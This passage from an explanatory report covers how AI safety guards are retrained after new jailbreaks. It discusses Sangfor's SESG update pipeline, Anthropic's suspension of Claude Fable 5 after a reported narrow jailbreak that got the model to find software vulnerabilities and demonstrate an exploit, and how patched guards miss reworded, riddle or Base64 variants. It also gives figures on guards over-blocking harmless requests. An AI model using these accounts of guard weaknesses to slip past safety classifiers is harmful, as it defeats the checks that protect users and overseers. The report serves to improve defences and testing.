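AdaptiveGuard flagged none of the false claims about territory and none of the dangerous safety advice, because such text looks ordinary. This is a serious weakness in any system that relies on detecting unusual prompts.

Sangfor's lead over the fixed guards is partly due to the choice of tests. The researchers built the tests largely from traffic that Sangfor's guard had misjudged, and other companies' rules may not prohibit a false statement about which country a city belongs to. The best fixed guard comes much closer to Sangfor's on classical Chinese, where the harmful requests themselves are more familiar.

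The updates did little damage to earlier gains. The guard's score on each threat never fell more than 1.5 points below its level just after the update for that threat. After all the updates, the guard scored slightly higher on five of six general benchmarks and 0.2 points lower on the other.

False alarms fell on the two threats for which the researchers report them. After the update for each threat, the share of harmless examples the guard flagged fell from 17.8% to 1.5% for gambling and from 66.9% to 1.7% for role plays. The researchers don't give a false-positive rate for ordinary customer traffic.

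They also tested the final guard on three published attacks, reproduced outside Sangfor's traffic, and report F1 scores of 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4. But these test sets contain only attacks, so precision is always 1 and recall is *F*/(2 − *F*), where *F* is the F1 score as a fraction. The guard therefore caught about 89%, 94% and 86% of the examples, still a large improvement on the original guard's 60%, 70% and 56%.

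Between April and June, 15 threats needed an update, and SESG handled 14 of them. The other was an attack in a language with little training data. SESG failed on it twice because the generators write that language poorly, and staff had to take over. Faster retraining does not fix a weakness the guard inherited from its generators if the same generators have to write the new training data.

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

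Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

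The reported bypass was a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one kind of task instead of a whole class of dangerous ones. It got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but outsiders with the report could repeat the comparison.

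Anthropic responded by training the new classifier and reports a success rate of over 99%. It says the model may still, in a very small fraction of cases, give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

Anthropic's statements do not disclose:

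- whether a model generated the training data, or how many examples there were
- whether Anthropic changed the guard's constitution
- how long the training took
- how well the classifier detects variations of the technique
- how many more harmless requests it blocks.

The dates give only an upper limit on how long the retraining took. The announcement came 18 days after the suspension, but Anthropic also had to obtain and review the evidence, run tests and negotiate with the government. Describing the attack apparently took some of that time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence. Training may have been a small part of the delay.

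When the new classifier wrongly flags a coding or debugging request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic had already set the guard to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak which got slightly past it would still reach only low-risk material.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives a better idea of the method by describing a later update to another guard. Staff spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to allow more harmless uses, with advice from outside experts, then made new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the system switched to a weaker model for biology requests about 85% less often. The update was meant to reduce false alarms, not stop an attack, so it doesn't show how Anthropic trained the June classifier. It does suggest that writing careful rules can take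 much longer than making the data.

False alarms in security work also fell later. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards than with Fable 5. Part of the reduction comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. So within three months of the suspension, Anthropic was allowing the general kind of work that the reported bypass had unlocked. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* reports that blocks fell by about another 55% from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 in Anthropic's early tests.

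Anthropic has also tried to speed up the first stages. It created a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and a team to monitor the reports around the clock. It required business customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to study attacks. With Fable 5.1, it relaxed this rule for eligible customers, who will later be able to store the data themselves.

Anthropic has published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks to help decide which reports are urgent. A jailbreak's rating depends on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily others can find it. Such a scale could also prevent unnecessary patches, each of which can make the guard worse in some other way.

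### How repeated patches go wrong

Suppose the shop retrains its guard on crossword attacks and tests both versions.

| Test | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Crossword attacks like the reported one | 20% caught | 99% caught |
| The same requests as riddles | 18% caught | 45% caught |
| Older attacks in Base64 | 94% caught | 81% caught |
| Ordinary customer questions | 0.05% flagged | 0.06% flagged |
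| Harmless crossword clues | 3% flagged | 40% flagged |

If the developer ran only the first test, the patch would look like a complete success.

The drop on Base64 can occur when a developer continues training the old guard on only the new examples. This changes weights that the guard needed for older attacks, and nothing in the new data corrects the change. SESG avoids this by retraining the base model on all the retained data each time, but this takes more compute as the data accumulates. At 15 threats every two months and about 2,500 examples per threat, a year of updates would add about 225,000 examples, more than the roughly 200,000 the original guard was trained on.

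To detect forgetting, a developer needs a stored test for every earlier attack, each scored separately. SESG's release rule uses such tests, but it compares each new version only with the one before. A score that fell by four points in each of six updates would pass every time and end up 24 points lower. Comparing each new score with the best earlier score on the same test would prevent this.

Retraining the guard on a new attack can also make it flag harmless text that resembles the attack. For the gambling update, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* reports that a new guard trained only on examples that were difficult for the existing guard, most of them harmful, flagged 8.8% of harmless gambling examples. The rate was 1.5% when the training data also included some easy examples.

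Harmless crossword clues, like innocent uses of ciphers, are so rare that wrongly flagging them would barely change the overall flag rate. The developer therefore needs to test the guard on harmless examples in the new form, as well as on a fixed sample of ordinary traffic. For the Fable 5 patch, the harmless examples would be a sample of routine debugging sessions.

Small increases can also add up. If each of 14 patches raises the flag rate by 0.03 percentage points, the total increase is 0.42 points. The developer should therefore test each version on the same ordinary traffic as the first. Peng and colleagues reset the guard's threshold after training to keep the refusal rate constant. But the guard may then miss more attacks of other kinds, so the developer has to repeat the tests for older attacks at the new threshold.

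A patch can work only on the reported form of an attack, as the riddles show. In Rapid Response, even with the best method, variations kept about 16 times as large a share of their original success rate as the familiar versions did. Anthropic's figure of over 99% covers only the reported technique, so we can infer little from it about what a determined attacker could do with a modified version.

Variations of the attack are a weak test of the patched guard if they come from the generator that made its training data, because they share the same patterns as that data. Other people or another model should write them. The developer should also run a new automated search for attacks against the patched guard. In the Rainbow Teaming experiment, such a search found many weaknesses that the stored attacks no longer revealed.

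Each new attack also lets the developer test whether earlier updates taught the guard anything general. The developer can run the attack on every stored version of the guard, since none of them has trained on it. Sangfor's results allow this comparison for mathematical notation, the last of the six attacks. The original guard scored 58.0 on it, and five updates for other attacks raised the score to 68.7. The update for mathematical notation raised it to 97.0.

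One of those five updates made the guard worse at this test before its release. The extra reinforcement learning in the role-play update improved the guard's scores on all five threats it had trained on, but lowered its score on mathematical notation from 73.2 to 68.7.
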